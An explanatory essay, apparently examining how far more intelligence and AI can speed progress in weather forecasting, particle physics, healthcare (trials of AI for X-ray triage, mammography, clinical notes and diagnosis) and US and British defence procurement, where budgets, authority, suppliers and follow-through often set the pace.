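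Better analysis helps too. In 2019 physicists expected the LHC's two largest experiments to detect pairs of Higgs bosons with a combined significance of about 4 standard deviations by the end of the collider's life, short of the 5 required for a discovery. By 2025 they expected more than 7, largely because they had become better at recognising the particles that Higgs bosons decay into. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so increasing it from 4 to 7 with more data alone would have taken about three times as many collisions. These are projections, but they suggest that better analysis can improve results as much as many extra years of collecting data.

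AI could also help to design better accelerators. The energy a proton can reach in a ring is proportional to the strength of the magnets multiplied by the ring's radius, so magnets twice as strong would allow a ring half the size. The proton stage of the new collider depends on much better magnets, and AI may do well at finding materials for them. The electron stage would gain little from stronger magnets, because electrons lose energy on bends, and at a given energy only a wider ring reduces the loss.

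The biggest savings may come from finding another way to get the data. In 1976 Carlo Rubbia and others proposed turning an accelerator that CERN already had into a collider of protons and antiprotons. Simon van der Meer had invented a way to concentrate the antiprotons into a usable beam. Physicists used this collider to find the W boson in 1983, six years before CERN's purpose-built electron collider opened.

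Some particle physics experiments don't need a collider. In 2023 a group at JILA, a research institute in Colorado, used trapped molecules to test whether an electron's charge is very slightly lopsided, as many explanations for the missing antimatter predict. They found no sign of it, and the measurement was precise enough to rule out some particles too heavy for the LHC to make. Such experiments can't replace a collider, because a null result does little to constrain theories that predict a smaller effect. But even without a new collider, good ideas would help physicists with many questions.

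### How errors grow in a weather forecast

Weather forecasters have far more data than particle physicists, and new measurements arrive every minute. Their difficulty is that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error in today's measurements grows into a large error in the forecast. In the simplest account, the error doubles at regular intervals:

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the doubling time in days. If a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless at 6.4 degrees, it lasts for six doublings, or 12 days. Cutting the starting error tenfold, to 0.01 degrees, would add 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days, for a total of 18.6 days.

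| Improvement in the starting measurements | Extra days if errors double daily | Every two days | Every five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 6.6 | 16.6 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 13.3 | 33.2 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 19.9 | 49.8 |

The returns diminish quickly, because each further 6.6 days of forecast requires measurements ten times better. But by this arithmetic, good enough measurements could extend a forecast to any length.

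The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is a limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast, because errors in small patterns grow faster than errors in large ones. An error in a gust spreads to a thunderstorm within hours, and from there to a weather system over days. Suppose an error in the largest patterns takes five days to ruin a forecast, and each time the size of the pattern halves, the error takes 63 per cent as long to spread to the size above, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. Measuring patterns half as large then adds 3.2 days to the forecast, halving the size again adds 2 days, then 1.25, and so on. The total approaches 13.5 days but never passes it, however small the patterns measured.

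Meteorologists now call this the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and people usually credit Lorenz with the resulting limit of about two weeks. But *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the number to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. At that rate, an error grows only about sevenfold in two weeks. Lorenz's 1969 model left out some processes that drive real weather systems, and he later acknowledged it was a poor guide to the actual limit.

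More realistic models have not changed the estimated two-week limit on weather forecasts very much. A 2019 study by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that measuring the initial state of the atmosphere ten times more accurately would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other simulations put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them. Two weeks was therefore a reasonable estimate, though it came from models and not from a law of physics.

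### Forecasts learned from past weather

Until recently, every major weather service made its forecasts by dividing the atmosphere into boxes and solving the equations of physics for each one. A machine-learned model is instead trained on about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead. It then uses each prediction as the input for the next.

In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running an AI model called AIFS alongside its physics-based system, which many meteorologists regard as the best in the world. In July 2025, the centre added an ensemble version of AIFS, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the outlook is. The table compares AIFS with the physics-based system.

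| | AIFS compared with the physics-based system |
|---|---|
| Most weather variables, several days ahead | Errors typically 5–15% lower |
| Rain | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Substantially more accurate |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | Less accurate, usually too weak |
| Speed of the ensemble | More than 10 times as fast |
| Energy used by the ensemble | About a thousandth |
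| Detail of the ensemble | 31 km grid instead of 9 km |

The accuracy figures come from Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, and the speed and energy figures from ECMWF. The gains are large for this field. For comparison, the centre's November 2024 upgrade to its physics-based system improved many scores by several per cent, the biggest gain from a single upgrade to the ensemble since 2011. By a common rule of thumb, forecasts gain about one day of useful range per decade, so a gain of half a day to a day in rain forecasts equals five to ten years of ordinary progress.

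The energy saving applies only to running the model. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration says that one of its new AI models uses 0.3 per cent of the computing resources that the older system uses for each forecast. But Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that such figures leave out training. AIFS also depends on physics-based software for its starting state and much of its training data, so the centre can't yet switch off the old methods.

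The new models are least reliable in extreme weather, when people most need a forecast. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* warns forecasters that some events, such as windstorms, are weaker in the model's forecasts than in the physics-based ensemble, though the model handles temperature extremes more consistently. A model trained on past weather may also do badly on a storm worse than any in the record. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known failures, but adds that the models can sometimes apply what they have learned from similar events in other regions.

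Still, these neural networks learned to forecast the weather well from 40 years of records. Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could do this just by learning from past data, and one estimate was that it would take 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate was for a forecaster who looks for a past day almost identical to today and copies what happened next. Neural networks can instead learn general rules from days that are only partly alike. Their success is good evidence for Noah Smith's guess that moving air follows usable regularities too complicated for people to write down.

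### Can a forecast last a month?

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a machine-learned model from Google DeepMind, to test the two-week limit. They did it like this:

1. They took the best estimate of the atmosphere at one moment in 2020 and ran a forecast from it.
2. They compared the forecast with what actually happened.
3. They calculated how to change the starting state so that the forecast would match better.
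4. They repeated this many times, gradually extending the period that the forecast had to match.

They did this for 732 starting times. The squared error of the ten-day forecasts fell by 86 per cent on average, which makes the typical error about 63 per cent smaller. For 61 of these starting times, they extended the matching period to 32 days, and the forecasts stayed useful by the normal standard for 27.5 days. The changes to the starting state were no larger than the usual errors in estimates of that state.

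The second step relies on knowing what the weather went on to do, which nobody making a real forecast knows. The method shows that a good starting state exists, but Vonich and Hakim say that finding one in real time remains an open question. It may be extremely hard, because in GraphCast the difference between two almost identical starting states doubles about every day, and 30 doublings multiply an error by about a billion. A forecaster who came close to the right starting state, but not close enough, would lose most of the benefit.

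The changes may have corrected for GraphCast's own faults as well as for errors in the measurements. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei. The changes reduced the squared error of four-day forecasts by 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

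Vonich and Hakim argue that the atmosphere's large patterns must be predictable for at least a month, since the forecasts matched the real weather rather than a simulation. They suggest that errors in small patterns may have only a weak effect on large ones. That is possible, but a forecast that follows the real weather for a month could exist even if no feasible measurement would let anyone choose it in advance.

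Another reason for caution, from Hassanzadeh and colleagues, is that machine-learned models lack the butterfly effect. They think this is because the training data leave out small, fast patterns. The models learn the average influence of those patterns on larger ones, without the rapid growth of errors that comes from tracking each gust. This makes them better at forecasting but less like the real atmosphere.

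They tested the idea on four versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the steps became shorter, errors grew more like those in physics-based models, and the useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of that drop may come from the model's own mistakes building up, since the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour one. But they found the same pattern in a much simpler system of equations, where they could control exactly what the models learned from. If they are right, a long forecast from a model that lacks the butterfly effect can't show whether the atmosphere has it.

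The two-week limit on predicting the weather of a particular day still stands in practice. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (December 2026) described an experimental model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead, and repeated that most of the information in the starting state is lost after about two weeks. The model predicts something easier, such as whether a whole week will be warmer than usual. It matches the physics-based system from the second week to the sixth. It also gives useful forecasts of the cloud patterns in the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow pulse of tropical rain that affects weather elsewhere, for about eight days longer than the physics-based system does. Farmers and power companies can use such forecasts even though nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular day a month ahead.

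Some forecast error also comes from fixable flaws in the measurements. On average, Vonich and Hakim's changes to the starting states strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Evidence from weather balloons suggests that the standard records do understate part of this circulation. Adding the average change to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent over 30 days, but a forecaster could make this correction without knowing how the weather would turn out.

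ECMWF is also trying to make better use of the measurements. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learns to forecast directly from satellite, balloon, ship and weather station readings, without first using a physics-based model to combine them into a picture of the whole atmosphere. The prototype can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest readings, but it uses only a limited part of the available data, so its early results are a poor guide to how much further ahead forecasts could reach.

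## Healthcare: better diagnosis does not by itself treat more patients

Patients often go untreated even when doctors know what is wrong and how to treat it. Hepatitis C, a virus that damages the liver, is an example. Since about 2014, doctors have been able to cure more than 95 per cent of patients with two or three months of pills. The World Health Organization estimates that between 2015 and 2022 health services diagnosed only 36 per cent of the people living with the infection and treated 20 per cent.

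A blood test detects the virus, so finding the remaining infected people takes more testing rather than more insight. Nearly half of the people diagnosed got no treatment. Once the pills are developed and approved, delivering them still takes clinics, staff, money and patients who come back.

AI could still greatly improve care wherever a shortage of expert judgement limits it. How often that happens depends on the illness, the country and the stage of treatment.

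### One patient with a cough

For example, a 62-year-old woman in England might have a cough that won't go away and turn out to have lung cancer. Poor judgement can delay her care at each step, but so can other things.

| Step | Where better thinking could help | What else causes delay |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking help | She may not know that a long cough matters | Fear, work, family |
| Seeing a GP | The GP may take it for an infection | Too few appointments |
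| Chest X-ray and report | The person reading it may miss the tumour | Too few people to read X-rays |
| CT scan | Deciding who needs one most urgently | Scanners and staff, plus extra scans that doctors order for fear of being sued |
| Biopsy and diagnosis | Interpreting the tissue | Clinic slots and meetings of specialists |
| Treatment | Choosing the best one | Operating theatres, beds, and whether she accepts it |
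| Follow-up | Spotting a relapse early | Appointments, and whether she attends |

In the United States, her insurer might also have to approve the scan and the treatment before either could happen.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether faster X-ray reports would speed up the rest of lung cancer diagnosis. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays that GPs had requested from five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, AI moved the X-rays that looked abnormal to the front of the reporting queue.

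The median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. But patients with lung cancer still waited 44 days from X-ray to diagnosis, compared with 46 days without prioritisation, a difference that chance could easily explain. They didn't start treatment any sooner, and their cancers were no less advanced at diagnosis.

Amdahl's law predicts roughly this. Saving 13 hours out of 46 days shortens the wait by about 1 per cent, and an instant report would shorten it by only about 4 per cent if the later steps took as long as before. Under NHS guidance, a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours. Only 477 of the 13,347 CT scans in the study happened that soon, though not all of them followed a suspicious X-ray.

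Reading X-rays faster can help much more if it changes what the hospital does next. In 2017 and 2018, one London hospital randomly assigned sessions to have radiographers report X-rays either immediately or within a day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reports and 63 days with slower ones. Only 49 patients had cancer, so the true difference could be much smaller. Diagnosis was probably faster because patients with immediate results went on to a CT scan quickly. The larger trial's researchers now want hospitals to book the scan before the patient leaves.

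Misjudgement delayed diagnosis for some patients in the larger trial. The median time to diagnosis was 38 days when the AI and the radiologist both flagged the X-ray as abnormal. It was 106 days for 53 of the 558 people with cancer, whose X-rays the AI flagged but whose radiologists reported nothing abnormal. Acting on the AI's warnings might have saved some of them two months. It would also have created a lot of work, because the AI's findings differed from the radiologists' on 30 per cent of all the X-rays. When experts reviewed those X-rays, they found something worth acting on in about a quarter.

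### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening has a better record with AI, probably because reading the images was a bottleneck. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, and breast radiologists are in short supply, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The university's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

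*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's final results. The table combines them with the earlier findings.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
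| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading work | 44% less | |

So radiologists found more cancers with much less work, but none of these results concerns waiting times. In a statement quoted by AJMC, lead author Jessie Gommers said radiologists could use the time saved on other clinical tasks, which "might shorten the waiting times for patients". That is possible, but the lung trial is a reason not to assume it.

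The effect on health is less certain. The 12 per cent fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The trial did meet its main aim, which was to show that AI was not much worse than two radiologists.

AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been noticed before the next screening. Finding them early may have spared some women harsher treatment, but it may have led others to have surgery for a tumour that would never have harmed them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor this kind of overdiagnosis. The higher share of cancers found doesn't show whether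 women benefited overall, because finding harmless tumours also raises that share.

Better software may not find many of the cancers that screening still misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one AI model on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. For cancers diagnosed between screenings, the figure was 44.5 per cent, no better than the older version's 45.0 per cent. Some of those tumours may not have been visible on the mammogram, in which case better software would have missed them too.

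### Less time on notes

American doctors spend more than two hours on medical records for every eight hours of appointments. An AI scribe listens to the appointment and drafts the note for the doctor to check. This replaces typing more than judgement, but it could give doctors more time with patients.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to neither for two months. One scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5 per cent compared with doctors without a scribe, while the other made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their appointments, which limited the savings. They also occasionally noticed errors serious enough to matter for the patient.

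Doctors with either scribe reported less exhaustion, as did doctors in a 66-person randomised trial in Wisconsin, where burnout fell by 20 per cent (Rethinking Clinical Trials, *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026*, 2026). Relief for doctors is a good reason to use scribes even if patients see no benefit. Neither trial reported whether patients waited less or became healthier.

In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians at five American academic medical centres who got a scribe with 6,772 who didn't. The clinicians with scribes spent about 13 minutes less on the records system per eight hours of appointments, and saw one extra patient every two weeks, an increase of 1.7 per cent. The study was not randomised, and most of the scribe users had chosen to take part.

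For a doctor with 24 hours of appointments a week, that saving comes to about 40 minutes, enough for one or two short visits. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that some of the time went to checking records, answering messages and dealing with test results. It is also possible that nobody added appointments to the schedule.

### When nobody uses the right answer

Language models are now better than many doctors at diagnosing from written information, but patients benefit only if someone acts on the diagnosis. In a study in *Science*, OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of difficult tasks, including real emergency department cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). OpenAI had released much stronger models by the time the study appeared.

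In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through a set of written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who couldn't scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors who had it could have scored much higher, but they either didn't get its best answer or didn't trust it.

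A later trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, had a better result. In it, 92 doctors chose tests and treatments for five simulated cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but took about two minutes longer per case. At that rate, a doctor who sees 30 patients a day would need an extra hour, which could lengthen queues.

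How doctors and AI work together also matters. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a system in which a clinician and an AI each make a diagnosis, and the AI then sets out where the two diagnoses agree and differ. The 70 clinicians in the trial scored 82 to 85 per cent with the system, depending on whether they or the AI went first, and 75 per cent with ordinary resources.

Patients who consult a chatbot directly often miss conditions that the model can identify on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, no better than people who used a search engine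 or any other method they chose. Newer models may be better at prompting people for details they leave out.

All four trials used written cases, so they couldn't measure waiting times or health.

### Why there are still radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology, and the Mayo Clinic had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since said he was thinking only of image analysis.

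A 2013 study by Dhanoa and colleagues timed radiologists in Vancouver and found that they spent about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. Radiologists also advise other doctors, supervise scans, teach, and carry out procedures such as biopsies. If AI did all the image reading, a hospital would need about 36 per cent fewer radiologists for the same number of patients. If the hospital then treated about 56 per cent more patients, it would need as many radiologists as before.

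The law often requires a doctor as well. American federal law requires a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, and many screening programmes, including Germany's, require two radiologists, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains. A radiologist who is liable for whatever the AI misses also has good reason to check every image herself, which uses up the time the AI was meant to save.

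These rules can change. American regulators allow an AI system to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a specialist. Sánchez reports that, in a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it caught 87 per cent of cases and cleared 91 per cent of those without the disease. Its maker accepts legal liability for its errors, and Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, pays for the test. But the system looks for only one disease, while a chest X-ray can show dozens.

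When AI reduces the work of reading each mammogram, programmes can also choose to screen more women. Recent guidelines recommend mammograms for women in their forties and early seventies, whom many programmes used to leave out. Suppose a programme that screens women aged 50 to 69 uses AI to cut its radiologists' reading by 44 per cent, then extends screening to women aged 45 to 74. It now screens about 50 per cent more women, so the total reading falls by only about 16 per cent.

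Demand for scans may not always grow as fast as AI's capacity to read them. If AI could read every kind of scan without supervision, and the law allowed it, hospitals might need far fewer radiologists. But in the first ten years after Hinton's prediction, AI's progress in reading scans was not enough to replace radiologists, whose job includes other tasks.

### Where doctors are scarce

Most of this evidence comes from countries with many doctors by world standards. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD's mostly rich countries. Indonesia has roughly 1,000 psychiatrists for nearly 300 million people, according to LSE's *Health systems are pouring billions into AI* (2026), so for many patients there the alternative to AI is no care. If expertise is the bottleneck in such places, the return to intelligence could be very high.

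*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, cites another reason for optimism. In poorer countries, about 60 per cent of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. Many of them presumably died because their care was poor, and better advice might have saved some.

Their own trial tested this in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training, see most of the patients there. The trial randomly gave 52 of 103 officers a GPT-4o-based tool that checked their notes during each visit and warned them of possible mistakes. The trial covered 9,691 patients in 2025.

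Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer named Njeri who says that without the tool, she would have sent one sick child home. Instead, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The tool led her to suspect the right illness, but the child also needed a specialist within reach.

Across the whole trial, the officers made better decisions with the tool. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74 per cent higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 per cent higher. The median visit took 11 minutes with or without the tool. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

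Patients' health did not clearly improve. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 per cent of patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

One reason may be that officers often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but officers followed only about 20 per cent in full. Another is that patients often didn't get the follow-up test or treatment, and the tool didn't raise the rate of either. Of the roughly 3,000 people whom officers classed as at risk of diabetes, fewer than 6 per cent had a test. Only about a fifth of patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment.

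This is not strong evidence against a high return elsewhere. The clinics belong to a private company that already audits its care, so they had less room to improve than most clinics. Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of treating diabetes or high blood pressure. GPT-4o was already an old model when the results came out.

Training may also make AI more useful. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in which 60 doctors took a 20-hour course on AI before working through written cases. Those with GPT-4o scored about 71 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for those without it. The gain was far larger than the one Goh and colleagues found among American doctors, perhaps because the Pakistani doctors scored lower without AI.

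The clearest gains come from trials in which AI saved specialists' time or gave patients an immediate answer. In Bangladesh, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) randomly chose days on which an AI system examined diabetic patients' eyes first, and patients it cleared could go home without seeing a specialist. On those days the clinic completed 1.59 patient visits per specialist per hour, 40 per cent more than the 1.14 it completed on other days. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, so an independent trial would be useful.

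In Rwanda, Wanjiku Mathenge and colleagues (2022) studied 275 people with diabetes who needed to see an eye specialist. Some got an AI's reading of their eye images immediately, while others waited several days for a person to read them. About 51 per cent of the first group went to the specialist, compared with 40 per cent of the second, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Even with an immediate result, nearly half did not go.

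## Defence procurement: when authority and incentives set the pace

A new weapon needs the agreement of an armed service, a defence ministry, a legislature and at least one company, and any of them can delay it even when the engineering is straightforward. Amodei lists such delays among the human constraints on intelligence. Engineering mistakes, which more intelligence could prevent, also delay weapons programmes, and both kinds of delay often occur in the same programme.

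### From a requirement to a working weapon

In the United States, a major weapon usually goes through these steps:

1. **Requirement.** A military service describes what it needs, such as a missile with a given range.
2. **Budget.** The service starts planning about two years before it expects to spend the money. The Pentagon and the president decide what to request, and Congress votes on it each year.
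3. **Contract.** Companies submit proposals and the service picks one. A losing company can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which has 100 days to rule.
4. **Development.** The winner designs the weapon and builds prototypes. Full development needs a formal permission called Milestone B.
5. **Testing.** Engineers check the weapon against its specification, then troops try it in realistic conditions.
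6. **Production.** The factory starts with small batches, often while tests continue. The weapon reaches "initial operational capability" when the first units have it and can use and maintain it.

If Congress hasn't passed a budget by October, a stopgap law usually funds existing programmes at last year's level and forbids new ones. A programme that is ready to start can be delayed for months.

According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Pentagon's major programmes are expected to take just over 12 years on average to reach initial capability. The 43 that have reached it took 11 years, and the 17 that haven't but have given a date are scheduled to take 12.4 years. Another 15 are excluded because their dates are secret or unreported. GAO thinks the average will rise, because several programmes have postponed their tests without changing the final date. Within a year,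 costs rose for 46 of the 72 programmes with cost data and fell for 16.

Annual budgets can't fully explain America's delays, because Britain sets defence budgets for several years at a time and its programmes also run late. Britain follows similar steps but divides authority differently. The Treasury has to approve the largest projects, and Parliament doesn't vote on individual weapons. In 2021 the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, examined 20 large programmes and found expected delays totalling about 21 years. By the end of that year the Ministry of Defence had paid £3.2 billion for the Ajax armoured vehicle without getting one the army could use, because noise and vibration were harming the crews. In December 2023 the audit office reported that the ministry's ten-year equipment plan would cost £16.9 billion more than the budget allowed, the largest gap since the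 plans began in 2012.

### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the US Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile that has stood in underground silos for about 50 years. The programme began in 2016. Boeing dropped out of the competition in 2019, which left Northrop Grumman as the only bidder, and full development started in September 2020.

Besides building the missile, the Air Force has to replace more than 600 silos, command bunkers and other facilities across five states. It had planned to reuse the old silos, then discovered that it couldn't. That was the main reason the estimated cost rose by 81 per cent, according to Defense One (2026). The estimate is now about $141 billion or more.

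A rise that large triggers the Nunn–McCurdy law, which requires the Pentagon to cancel the programme unless the defence secretary certifies that it is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. The Air Force reported the breach in January 2024. In July the Pentagon decided to continue the programme but withdrew its Milestone B permission. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) reports that officials planned to regain that permission by the end of 2026 and have the first missiles ready in the early 2030s. If they keep to that plan, Sentinel will have taken more than six years to return to the stage it reached in 2020.

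GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) lists what the Air Force still had to fix, including an overall schedule, the tools for developing software and the design of the launch facility. The Air Force had no written plan for managing the risks of switching from the Minuteman III to its replacement, although its leaders called the switch the most complex construction project in the service's history. The Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than it intended.

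Even the date of the first test flight is hard to interpret, because the Air Force has changed the test. In February 2026 GAO gave the date as March 2028, about four years late, while the Air Force told Stars and Stripes (2026) that the flight could happen in 2027. The Air Force originally planned to launch the first missile from a silo, but the first five will now take off from a pad above ground. Flying the missile sooner is sensible, because engineers will learn about its faults sooner. But the silos caused most of the overrun, and the first launch from one has moved to the spring of 2030, two years later than planned.

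### Which delays could better thinking prevent?

Before 2020, a more capable planner might have questioned the plan to reuse the silos. She would still have needed to send people to inspect the 50-year-old concrete, because nobody can deduce its condition from an office. Her advantage would have been knowing that the inspection was worth doing before the Air Force signed a development contract.

Better engineering could also reduce the risk from new technology. Sentinel depends on 15 critical technologies, of which four are mature. Suppose each of the other 11 independently has a 90 per cent chance of being ready on time. The chance that all 11 will be is 0.9¹¹, or about 31 per cent. If better engineering raised each chance to 95 per cent, the combined chance would rise to about 57 per cent.

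Programmes can get the same benefit without extra intelligence by leaving out technologies that aren't ready. The Pentagon's rapid route is supposed to deliver a prototype or a usable weapon within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route from 2018 to 2025 began with immature technologies. The F-15EX, a new version of a fighter that first flew in the 1970s, began with mature technologies and reached full production within five years.

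The Constellation frigate shows how a sensible plan can fail when requirements change. The US Navy chose an existing Italian ship so that it would need only limited changes, but then asked for so many that the expected weight grew by more than 1,100 tonnes. More than three years after construction began, the shipbuilder still hadn't finished the functional design. In November 2025 the Navy cut its order from 20 ships to two, and in 2026 it was considering cancelling those too. An AI could have predicted how each change would affect the ship's weight, but admirals would still have had to give up some of what they wanted.

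The table sorts the main causes of delay, using examples mostly from GAO's assessment.

| Cause | Example | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor foresight or design | Sentinel's silos | Identify the problem earlier |
| Changed requirements | Constellation's extra weight | Predict the cost of each change |
| Annual budgets | A tight budget stretched production of a nuclear cruise missile by a year and added $347 million | Show what the delay will cost |
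| Protests | A losing bidder's protest overturned the choice of a tanker aircraft in 2008 | Help officials run a contest that is harder to challenge |
| Single suppliers | Two hypersonic weapons and a destroyer depend on one missile production line, whose faults delayed deliveries | Spot the weak point, though someone has to fix the line or build another |
| Skilled-labour shortages | One programme office lost 38 per cent of its core staff in a year and replaced a third of them | Do some of the office work, but little of the welding |

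Bid protests probably matter less than people in the industry suggest. Mark Arena and colleagues at RAND found in 2018 that companies protested fewer than 0.3 per cent of Pentagon contracts.

The shortage of suppliers is harder to fix. In *Senate Hearing 119-309*, a U.S. senator said that more than 20,000 suppliers had left Navy shipbuilding in 20 years. At a Reagan Foundation event, the moderator quoted the defence secretary as saying that the United States had gone from 51 prime contractors after the Cold War to about five. When only one company can make something, officials can't easily threaten to go elsewhere, even if they know the company is doing badly.

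The programme to put new engines on the B-52 bomber was delayed first by a technical problem and then by officials. Tests showed that air was entering the engines unevenly, so engineers had to redesign the inlet. Computer models checked against wind-tunnel results gave them confidence in the new design, and they had solved the problem by June 2025. By October the programme was technically ready for full development, but officials held it back to study whether the upgrade was worth the money. An AI that solved the inlet problem in a day would have saved a lot of engineering work, but the programme would still have needed the officials' permission.

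### AI in the purchasing office

The Pentagon is already using AI for some of the paperwork. Since 2023 it has tested Acqbot, a tool that drafts contract documents for officials to review. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Staff can use the models to write documents, summarise contracts and search regulations.

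Few savings have been measured, and the most impressive ones come from organisations with an interest in the result. In the same month, the Navy announced that it would spend $448 million on Ship OS, a system for shipyards built on Palantir software. It said that a trial at the submarine builder Electric Boat had cut schedule planning from 160 hours to under ten minutes, and that reviews of materials at another shipyard had fallen from weeks to less than an hour.

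These speed-ups are very large, but they apply to small parts of the job. One person would take four weeks to do 160 hours of work. If a submarine takes seven years to build, saving those four weeks once shortens the project by about 1 per cent. The gain could be larger if planners now reschedule whenever a part arrives late, which was impractical when each schedule took so long to make, but they still have to wait for the part.

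GAO reports that engineers have written about 18 per cent of the code for Sentinel's software, and that the total has hardly changed since late 2024. They stopped to work out what the software needs to do. Using AI to write code faster would not help much until they finish, though AI might find gaps or contradictions in the requirements. More of the code than the programme expected also needs certification for use with nuclear weapons.

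The T-7A, an Air Force training jet, shows that an aircraft can be designed quickly and still enter service late. Boeing and its partner Saab used detailed computer models to go from concept to first flight in about three years. The Air Force chose the plane in 2018 and expected it to enter service in 2024, but later postponed that to 2027 or beyond. The ejection system wasn't safe enough for some pilots, and parts were in short supply. AI may do better than the design tools of the 2010s, but a new aircraft will still need suppliers and flight tests.

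### The reforms of 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to simplify how it buys weapons. In November the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, abolished the central system that the military services had used for two decades to develop and approve requirements. He also published a strategy for getting weapons to troops faster and managing related weapons together. In December Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to make more use of commercial products and creating "portfolio acquisition executives", who can change or stop the development of weapons in their group.

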